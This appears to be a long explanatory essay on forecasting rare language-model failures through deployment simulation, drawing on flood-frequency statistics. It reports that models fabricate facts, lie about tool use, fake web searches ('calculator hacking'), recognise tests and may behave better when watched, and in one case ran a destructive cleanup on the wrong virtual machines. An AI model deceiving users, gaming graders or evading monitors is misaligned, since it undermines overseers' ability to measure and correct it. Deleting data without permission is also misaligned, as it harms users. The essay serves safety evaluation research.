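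The test inputs are real requests, in roughly the proportions users send them. The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would react to it over several turns. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated more turns and found no meaningful improvement.

They tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The sample included only conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before they reply, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts provide little evidence about how the models behave in those settings.

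The main test was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates, which came from a two-week period that began a week after the release. The April forecasts came too late to inform the release decision, but nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcome.

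Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual safety test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine of the behaviors, all involving harmful content. The other method assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, the model before it.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

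The simulation was good at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Across three updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

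Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts involved extremist content. None of the models produced any in that test, so the test predicted no change each time, although the real rate rose or fell by a factor of 2.5 or more. Random traffic was more informative because it contained a few extremist replies.

The forecast rates were also strongly correlated with the real ones. Across 60 pairs of a behavior and a release, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

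| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Saying in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

For the 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between the simulation's forecast and the actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The typical error is also similar, a factor of 1.75 for the simulation and 1.8 for the old rates. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviors are over 100 times as common as others in every model.

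The registered test reached a similar verdict. It scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If a behavior occurs K times in N replies and the forecast rate is f, the score is

−[K·log f + (N − K)·log(1 − f)]/N

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the old rates. The forecasts therefore did not beat the assumption that nothing would change.

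This average depends mostly on the most common behaviors. The simulation lost the most on fabricated facts and gained almost as much on lying about tools. If fabricated facts alone were left out, the simulation would have the better average. Its gain on extremism was only about one-seventieth of its gain on lying about tools. The registered score is therefore a poor guide to rare failures, whether or not it favors the simulation.

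Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. It was more accurate than the old rates for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This comparison favors the simulation, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviors selected because they changed. Before release, a developer doesn't know which behaviors those will be. Still, the old rates can't predict a change, and the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

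After seeing the real rates, Williams and colleagues found a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts too weak. They also found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. The table shows the p-values for the simulation's advantage at each stage. A small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the advantage.

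| Forecasts | Against old rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, before seeing the outcome | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

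### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The forecast also implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, when the rate actually rose.

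The error is too large to be due to chance. The simulation used about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases. The real rate would have produced about 70.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Let r(5.4→5.2) be its rate of misbehavior when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast, and r(5.4→5.4) its rate when it replays its own. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

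forecast/actual = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/actual]

Both ratios compare results from the same model. The first measures the effect of changing the conversations while the test environment stays the same, and the second measures the effect of changing the test environment while the conversations stay the same. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software in the simulation and in the real product, which they have since corrected. The same weakness hid Anthropic's serving faults, because the tested version differed slightly from the one users received.

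Changes in the conversations had a small effect, which is encouraging, but these releases came out within months of each other and offered users similar features. The effect could be much larger after an update that adds a new ability.

The simulation did better at finding calculator hacking than at forecasting its frequency. Williams and colleagues applied their automated search to a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behavior, so OpenAI could have known about it before users encountered it. This is only one success, with a fairly common behavior, so it gives little assurance that the search would find rarer ones.

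### Simulating tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result can depend on files or servers that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the added information, and 49.5% of the time, about the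 rate expected from guessing, when it had all of it.

That is good evidence that the simulated sessions look realistic, at least to the judge. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because they may depend on a detail the imitator gets wrong, such as whether a server accepts an old password.

### Variation within a deployment

Rates of misbehavior also change between updates. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each deployment with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. The median behavior varied more within a deployment than it changed at an update, but for roughly the quarter of behaviors that varied most, updates made more difference.

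The failure rate therefore changes during a deployment, so there is no single rate to forecast. Some of the variation comes from changes in what users ask, and some from changes that OpenAI makes after release, including new system prompts. The study can't separate these causes. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that using only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. A shorter window would better match current conditions but would contain fewer conversations. Flood forecasters face the same tradeoff when conditions shift partway through a river's record.

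### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. They predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 64% of the time, slightly better than chance. An outside tester also can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for dishonest behaviors from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

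In a separate analysis on its alignment blog, OpenAI compared WildChat forecasts with the real rates when its other safeguards were running. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside group could use such forecasts to tell common failures from uncommon ones, but it could easily miss a doubling in a failure's rate after an update.

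### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use, which makes the measured failure rate too low. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and otherwise misbehaves once in 10,000 replies. If it recognizes 99% of test inputs, the measured rate will be one in a million, 100 times too low. Adding more inputs of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

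Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable different tests are. They showed complete conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also had monitors read the model's private reasoning for signs of metagaming, meaning thoughts about how someone will grade or oversee its work.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as an evaluation | Metagaming in the reasoning |
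|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Standard evaluations | 98.9% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

The standard evaluations covered mathematics, coding, cheating and scheming. GPT-5.2 recognized nearly all of them as evaluations, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that it mistook for evaluations came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

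A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. In real traffic, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test (one that checks for behavior such as deception) in 0.018% of cases. The rate was 27% in the evaluations for scheming. It was zero in the mathematics and coding tests, even though the model could identify these as tests almost every time. The bias is therefore probably worst in the evaluations designed to catch deliberate misbehavior, where it would also do the most harm.

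Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, but a newer model may notice the ones that remain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, describes a simulation of employees' coding sessions. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior. That check can't remove cases in which a model recognized the test without mentioning it.

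The outside evaluator Apollo Research found higher rates in its own scenarios. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples. Because these mentions were so common and Apollo had only a few days for testing, it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

### Failures too rare to appear

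Deployment simulation accounts for changes in the model and, to some extent, in the query mix. It uses each behavior's rate in the sample as the forecast and doesn't extrapolate the tail, so a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a once-in-10-million failure.

The limit is stricter for a kind of failure that nobody is looking for, because a single example may not attract attention. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind with at least ten cases in the sample. They then calculated how common a failure must be to produce ten cases almost every time. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. With N replies, the threshold θ therefore satisfies

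P(fewer than 10 cases | N, θ) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

For N = 700,000, θ is about 1 in 35,000, or 20 cases on average. The search of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehavior, which is evidence against new kinds more common than 1 in 35,000, provided that the search detects any kind with ten examples. A failure with a rate of one in a million would have appeared about 0.7 times on average.

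The rarest behavior in the forecasting test, a statement in GPT-5.4's reasoning that it was being tested, appeared in about one in 45,000 replies. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about failures that occur once in a million or a billion replies. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling conversations that are more likely to cause misbehavior and then correcting for that choice, though this could still miss risks that a new feature introduces.

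A developer could also combine the two methods by replaying recent conversations, measuring p for each one under the new model, and fitting a line to the highest risk scores. The inputs and the model would then both be current, but the forecast would still depend on the shape of the tail. Any fault in the test environment would also affect the forecast, and an error like the one for calculator hacking could shift the whole line.

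### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, but readers have had little chance to check them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) predicts rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, including 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies. It also predicts that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that misrepresenting finished work will fall by about 30%. The simulation found no calculator hacking.

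For the July forecasts, OpenAI improved the comparison by simulating both models, instead of comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real rate. If the test environment distorts both simulated rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the predicted change. Judging by the published figures for GPT-5.4, this seems to help a little. The simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 63.4, so this forecast is much closer than the simulated rate of 36.5. Across the nine kinds of harmful content in Challenging Prompts, the same adjustment reduces the typical error from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4.

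OpenAI also checked the environment by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These errors exclude changes in the conversations, so a real forecast's errors are likely to be larger. The company called a predicted change significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and it did not correct for the number of behaviors tested. With 20 behaviors, chance alone would produce up to about two such changes on average.

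In the same card, OpenAI could not report how accurate its previous forecasts had been. It had estimated rates for GPT-5.5 before the model's release, but then changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison impossible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future.

Graders can change too. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 out of 1 on a test for hateful content in its own system card. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. In the July card, which merged the tests for hate and harassment, GPT-5.5 scored 1.000. A developer that doesn't apply the old grader to the new traffic can mistake a change in measurement for a change in the model.

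OpenAI was able to roughly check one forecast in the July card. The simulation of employees' coding sessions predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that a user would object to, such as deleting data without permission. When employees began using the model, OpenAI's monitors found increases "of similar magnitude". In one case, a user had authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others, which may have erased unsaved work.

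In September, the GPT-6 Astra card forecast fewer such actions in employees' coding sessions. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that result excludes only rates above about 1 in 18,000 tasks. The card's sections on safety and alignment don't compare July's ChatGPT forecasts with what happened after the release.

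Such a comparison would also have to specify which version of GPT-5.6 Sol it covers. In August, OpenAI released a new version under the same name, while the July version remained in use in some of its products.

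## How should the uncertainty be stated?

A forecast of rare failures can be wrong because the sample was small, the tail has a different shape from the fitted curve, the measurements were faulty, or conditions changed after the test. A standard confidence interval accounts for few of these sources of error. USGS (2010) lists nearly the same ones for floods, where the accuracy of a 100-year estimate depends on how much data there is, how accurate the data is, how well it fits the chosen distribution, and whether land use or climate has changed.

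| Source of error | Flood estimate | Language-model forecast | In a standard interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Short record | Few test inputs | Yes |
| Tail model | Gumbel curve for a heavy tail | Straight line for a tail that bends | Only partly, if the analyst also estimates the shape |
| Measurement | Flow inferred from high-water marks | Grader mislabels replies | Usually not |
| Change | New reservoir upstream | New users or a new system prompt | No |

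Williams and colleagues found about three cases of calculator hacking in the simulation OpenAI used to forecast its rate in GPT-5.4. That count gives an exact 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000 replies. The interval doesn't account for faults in the test environment, and the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

### Counting failures

Suppose K of N test replies fail. The most common 95% interval is the observed rate r̂ = K/N, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

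standard error = √[r̂(1 − r̂)/N]

If a test finds no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against this formula for the interval in tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When failures are rare, it can also be inaccurate in much larger tests, because its accuracy depends on the number of failures. If the true rate is one in a million, 37% of million-reply tests will contain no failure, so the nominal 95% interval will contain the true rate only 63% of the time.

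The Clopper–Pearson bound, also called the exact binomial bound, avoids this problem by extending the rule of three to tests that did find failures. The 95% upper bound is the rate r that satisfies

P(K or fewer failures in N replies | r) = 0.05

After a million replies, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million if none failed and 4.7 per million if one did. Whatever the true rate is, the bound will be at or above it in at least 95% of tests, provided that the replies are independent, all have the same chance of failing, and are labeled correctly.

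Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. They tested the methods on simulated models whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their results are weak evidence about failure rates near one in a million. In a safety test, a bound that is somewhat too high is also less harmful than one that is too low.

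The Jeffreys estimate is (K + ½)/(N + 1). It is a Bayesian estimate, so the analyst starts with a prior distribution (a set of weights on the possible rates) and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the results. Williams and colleagues use the estimate so that a count of zero failures never produces a forecast of zero, which would get an infinitely bad score if one failure occurred.

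The table compares the methods for a test with no failures in a million replies.

| Method | Estimate, per million | 95% upper bound, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 | 0 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 | 3.0 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Software often reports a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, whose upper limit is 3.7 because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

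The Jeffreys estimate of 0.5 per million comes entirely from the prior and the size of the test. If the same model were tested on only 1,000 replies and none failed, the estimate would be 500 per million. If developers publish K and N with the estimate, readers can see how much of it is based on evidence.

### Intervals for an extrapolated tail

The standard-error formula for a tail forecast gives a symmetric interval, but the real uncertainty is lopsided. A profile-likelihood interval allows for this. For each candidate value of the tail quantile, the analyst adjusts the curve's other parameters to fit the data as well as possible and records the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data under that curve). The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Martins and Clarke (1993) describe how to compute such intervals for the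 100-year flood.

In the earlier worked forecast, the riskiest of 100,000 inputs had a p of 0.017, estimated from the ten highest of 1,000 scores. For an exponential tail with an estimated scale of σ̂, a true scale of σ lowers the log-likelihood by

10·[ln(σ/σ̂) + σ̂/σ − 1]

The log-likelihood stays within 1.92 of its maximum when σ is between 0.57 and 2.0 times the estimate, which gives an interval for p of 0.001 to 0.30. Taking two standard errors either way gives about 0.0002 to 0.15. This symmetric interval puts both limits too low, and the upper limit matters more for safety.

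Both intervals assume an exponential tail. If the analyst also estimates the shape parameter ξ from the ten scores, its standard error is about 0.32, so the analyst can't easily rule out ξ = 0.5, which would put p close to 1. The resulting interval is wide, but it fairly reflects how much the analyst can learn from ten scores.

Another method, the bootstrap, measures uncertainty by resampling the data. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, refits the curve, and does this thousands of times. UKCEH (2025), Britain's hydrology research center, explains that the limits of the 95% interval are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the resulting estimates. The analyst can instead use the standard deviation of the estimates to make a symmetric interval, but its lower limit may fall as the return period rises, even though a 1,000-year flood can't be smaller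 than a 100-year flood.

The bootstrap is weakest in the tail, because no resample can contain a value more extreme than the largest in the original data. About 37% of resamples leave out that largest value. If the test contained no failures, or no example of a rare jailbreak, the resamples won't contain any either. The analyst can draw new samples from the fitted curve instead, which produces more extreme values but assumes the curve's shape is correct. Resampling also can't remove the bias of a short record. Patel and Schneider consider the bootstrap reliable for yearly extremes only when the record is longer than about 30 years.

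### Averaging over the possible curves

An interval describes the uncertainty, but a developer may need a single probability for a decision. The Bayesian predictive distribution provides one by averaging the chance of an extreme over all plausible parameter values, weighted by how well they fit the data and the prior. For an exponential tail, a standard prior gives a simple formula. If the analyst estimates the scale σ̂ from k scores, the chance that a new score in the tail exceeds the starting point by more than x is

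(1 + x/(kσ̂))^(−k)

The best-fit curve puts the chance of exceeding x at exp(−x/σ̂), which is always smaller than the chance averaged over the plausible scales. The average is higher because a scale above the estimate raises the chance of an extreme by more than a scale equally far below lowers it. This average, called the predictive distribution, has a heavy tail with shape parameter ξ = 1/k, even though every curve in it is exponential.

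| Scores fitted | Test inputs | Best-fit chance of exceeding the level | Predictive chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1.5 million |

The difference would also show up in repeated tests, so it is not just a matter of Bayesian opinion. If many developers each tested 1,000 inputs from exponential tails and estimated a 1-in-100,000 level from the average of the ten excesses, an average of about one new input in 19,000 would exceed the estimated level. With ten scores, the level with a predictive chance of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a p of 0.09 instead of 0.017.

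The same averaging can extend to ξ, as it did in the reanalysis of the Venezuelan rainstorm, or to several types of curve. It then covers uncertainty about the tail model, but only among the curves included. With few data, the result also depends on the prior.

### How US flood agencies report intervals

US federal agencies estimate floods using USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*, known as Bulletin 17C and published in 2018. An analyst fits a log-Pearson type III curve to a river's yearly peak flows and reports confidence limits. These limits can apply to the flow at a fixed probability or to the probability of exceeding a fixed flow. A developer can likewise report an interval for the riskiest input's p or for how often p exceeds 0.5.

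Bulletin 17C's intervals include the uncertainty in the curve's skewness, both at the gauge and across the region. Engineers can also enter a range for a flood whose exact size is unknown, which allows for some measurement error. They rarely measure the largest floods directly, and their estimates are often off by more than 25%. But the intervals assume that the log-Pearson curve is right and that conditions stay the same.

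Legal Planet's *The Dark Art of Estimating Flood Risks* (2017) gives an example of such an interval from an older National Research Council report. The estimated 100-year flood was 4,310 cubic feet per second, with 90% confidence limits of 3,008 and 6,176. Each limit differs from the estimate by a factor of 1.43. The 90% means that if analysts repeated the method on many records, 90% of their intervals should contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often misread the confidence level as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. That reading is correct for a Bayesian interval, given its prior.

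Confidence intervals do not always contain the true value as often as stated. Stedinger (1983), in *Confidence Intervals for Design Events*, found that intervals from Bulletins 17A and 17B, two earlier editions of Bulletin 17C, often contained the true flood less frequently than they should. *Flood Frequency Confidence Bounds* (2008) tested the 17B method on 100 artificial records, each 100 years long, for each of three California rivers. It judged the method unreliable because the estimates of the 100- to 500-year floods varied so much. The artificial floods came from hand-drawn curves, not log-Pearson ones, so the errors reflect the choice of curve as well as the short records. Bulletin 17C calculates the intervals differently.

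Nobody knows a river's true 100-year flood, but hydrologists can check a curve against years they left out of the fit. Kochanek, Renard and colleagues (2014), in *A data-based comparison of flood frequency analysis methods used in France*, did this at 483 gauges with more than 40 years of data. They fitted curves to 20 randomly chosen years at each gauge and compared them with the remaining years. If the estimate of a 10-year flood is right, each of those remaining years has a 10% chance of exceeding it.

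When a generalized extreme value curve was fitted to each gauge alone, the years left out of the fit at about 20% of gauges included a flood that was impossible under the curve. The short records had produced bounded tails with upper limits that were too low. Adding information from other gauges made the curves much more reliable.

This test covered best-fit curves, not intervals. An analyst who had averaged over the plausible shapes, including heavy tails, would have given those floods a small probability instead of zero. *Data‐based comparison of frequency analysis methods* (Renard, Kochanek and colleagues, 2013) uses this kind of predictive distribution to check uncertainty estimates as well. The French study also didn't test how well the curves work when conditions change, because it chose its years at random instead of holding back the latest ones. With 40 to 100 years of data per gauge,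 it could not check estimates of the 1,000-year flood.

### When the grader makes mistakes

False alarms from the grader limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. Suppose a model's true failure rate is one in a million, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. In a million conversations, it will flag about 100 harmless replies and one real failure. The exact 95% interval for 101 flags is 82 to 123 per million, which is narrow but about 100 times too high. Testing a billion conversations would narrow the interval further without correcting this error.

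Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve the problem, because the number of flags varies by about 10 from sample to sample, which is ten times the number of real failures. The developer would also have to know the false-alarm rate to within about 1%, and measuring it that precisely would take around 100 million replies already known to be harmless.

Human review works better because there are few flags to check. Reviewers read the 101 flagged replies and confirm one, so the developer calculates the interval from a single failure and gets an upper bound of 4.7 per million instead of more than 100. But the reviewers must be accurate too. If they wrongly confirm one in 100 harmless replies, they will add about one false case to the real one.

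Some graders already have very few false alarms. Williams and colleagues report extremist content in only 0.1 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5's real traffic. The false alarm rate in that sample can't have been higher, since every false alarm would have counted as a case.

Missed failures are harder to estimate because they are hidden among nearly a million replies that the grader passed. If reviewers read 10,000 of these at random and find no failure, the rule of three only limits the missed failures to 300 per million. To get the limit down to one per million, they would have to read three million replies. There are cheaper methods, but each needs an assumption:

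- The developer can plant known failures and count how many the grader catches. The planted failures must be as hard to spot as real ones.
- Reviewers can read the passed replies that the grader found most suspicious. This misses any failure that looked entirely harmless to the grader.
- A second grader can check the same replies. If one grader finds 60 real failures, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50/40 = 75. This assumes that the graders miss failures independently. Two similar language models probably miss many of the same ones, in which case the total is too low.

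The share of missed failures can also change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues, whose graders rely on the model's private reasoning, warn that future models may reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions. The measured rate of deception could then fall while the true rate stayed the same.

Comparing a forecast with real traffic won't reveal such errors if the developer uses the same grader for both. If the true rate is one failure per million, but the grader raises 100 false alarms per million both in the simulation and after release, a forecast of 101 per million will look accurate.

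### When test inputs are not independent

A million conversations contain less information than a million independent ones if many come from the same users. Suppose each user contributes b conversations, and the correlation between the results of two conversations from one user is ρ. The effective sample size is roughly

m/[1 + (b − 1)ρ]

With ten conversations from each of 100,000 users and a ρ of 0.5, a million conversations provide as much information as about 180,000 independent ones, and the bound after a clean test rises from 3 to about 16 per million. Because ρ can't be estimated from a clean test, it is safer to count users instead of conversations. This gives a bound of 30 per million, which holds however similar each user's conversations are, as long as the users are independent of one another.

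Sampling the same question repeatedly causes the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analyzing language-model tests, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple after correcting for this. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing eight ninths of the sample. The usual correction, a clustered standard error, adds a term for results that vary together within a group. It fails for clean tests because it is still zero when every result is the same. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, small tests were also a problem, because the correction gave intervals that were too narrow.

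Copied prompts can make a failure rate look far more certain than it is. If 50 different prompts cause 50 failures in a million replies, the exact 95% interval is 37 to 66 per million. If all 50 failures come from copies of one prompt that circulated online, the developer has in effect observed one event, and the interval widens to about 1 to 280 per million, assuming every such prompt arrives in 50 copies.

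Faults in the serving software can affect every conversation at once. For such a fault, a million replies collected in one afternoon are closer to one observation than to a million, and a test spread over 30 days gives about 30 chances to observe it.

Flood and climate analysts face similar clustering when one storm produces several extreme days. They can group neighboring extremes and keep only the highest from each group, though Patel and Schneider point out that estimating the amount of clustering adds uncertainty. A developer can keep only the highest risk score from each user or family of prompts before fitting the tail. The forecast is then for the number of users or prompt families with an extreme score, not the number of replies.

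### Conditions and expiry

Conformal prediction, a method based on ranking, gives a guarantee without assuming any tail shape. If a new input comes from the same distribution as m tested ones and all are independent, the chance that its score exceeds the highest test score is at most 1/(m + 1). A one-in-a-billion guarantee therefore needs about a billion test inputs. The guarantee also fails if the mix of queries changes, unless the developer can reweight the scores, which requires information from outside the test data about how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

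Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. Past errors can show how far forecasts tend to miss when conditions change, but only for similar updates and for failures common enough to count. A forecast should therefore come with the conditions under which it holds and an expiry date.

Suppose the grader in the million-conversation example caught 160 of 200 planted failures, or 80%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 85%. Dividing the one confirmed failure by 80% gives an estimate of 1.25 per million. Combining the extremes of the two 95% intervals gives a range of 0.03 to 7.5 per million, with at least 90% confidence. The developer might publish this statement:

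> We forecast that this model will give dangerous chemical instructions in about 1.25 of every million chat replies, with a range of 0.03 to 7.5 (at least 90% confidence). On average, that is 3 to 750 failures per 100 million replies. We tested one million conversations from 1–14 March, one per user. The grader flagged 101 replies, and human reviewers confirmed one failure. The grader caught 160 of 200 planted failures. The range accounts for sampling error and the measured share of missed failures; we did not extrapolate a tail. We assume that users are independent, reviewers label replies correctly, real failures are as easy to detect as planted ones, and the query mix and serving software match those in the test. The forecast does not cover business accounts, agents with tools, or new jailbreaks, and the test may have missed any existing kind of request that makes up less than 3 in a million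 conversations. The forecast expires 30 days after release, or immediately if we change the model, system prompt, tools or serving software, or if any tracked kind of request more than doubles its share of traffic. To check the forecast, we will apply the same grader and human review to one million new conversations from days 8–21 after release, and publish the result whether or not it falls within the range.

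## Which of hydrology's remedies carry over to AI systems?

Hydrologists reduce a forecast's uncertainty with information from similar rivers, traces of old floods and computer simulations, and they allow for what remains with safety margins and regular revisions. Each of these remedies has a counterpart for language models. Unlike hydrologists, developers can also measure much of the tail directly and retrain the model so that its tail is easier to forecast.

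### Pooling related models

To pool flood records from several rivers, hydrologists often divide each river's floods by that river's average flood and fit one curve to all the scaled values. They then multiply the result by the average flood of the river they are studying. This gives every river's floods the same tail shape but keeps their differences in size. The standard US method borrows less from other rivers. According to USGS, analysts average the skewness at a gauge with a regional value.

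A developer can treat the scale of the tail, σ, in the same way. The ten highest of 1,000 scores give an estimate of σ with a standard error of about 32%. Suppose the developer has fitted ten earlier models in the same way, so that their average has a standard error of 10%, and that the true scales of related models differ by about 20%. The average then predicts the new model's scale with an error of √(10² + 20²), or 22%. Weighting each estimate by 1 over its squared error gives

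combined error = 1/√(1/0.32² + 1/0.22²) ≈ 18%

This cuts the standard error of a forecast for 100,000 inputs from 2.2σ to about 1.3σ. The gain is smaller if the developer tested all the models on the same prompts, because one unusual sample then affects every estimate.

The level of risk is much less safe to borrow from other models than the scale of the tail. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sent prompts from a single distribution to ten open models, and the share of replies that reached 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.1% for one model to 100% for another. Pooling also can't reveal a rare kind of input that every model's test left out. Pooling is still worth doing to estimate the scale of the tail, provided that the developer measures how much that scale varies between models.

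### Incident records

Many floods left evidence before anyone installed a gauge. Under the US guidelines, analysts can use newspaper accounts and traces of ancient floods, such as sediment. *Historical and Paleoflood Analyses for Probabilistic Flood-Hazard Assessments* (Harden, Ryberg and colleagues, 2021), prepared with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives guidelines for doing this.

Old evidence helps even when it shows that nothing happened. Suppose a river exceeded a level X₀ in k of the h years before measurements began, with peaks y₁ to yₖ, and stayed below X₀ in the rest. If F is the probability of staying below a level and f is the corresponding density, the old years multiply the likelihood of a fitted curve by

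F(X₀)^(h − k) · f(y₁) · … · f(yₖ)

The analyst needs to know only that a larger flood would have left a trace, not how large the smaller floods were. On the Ahr, adding five historical floods changed the estimates drastically.

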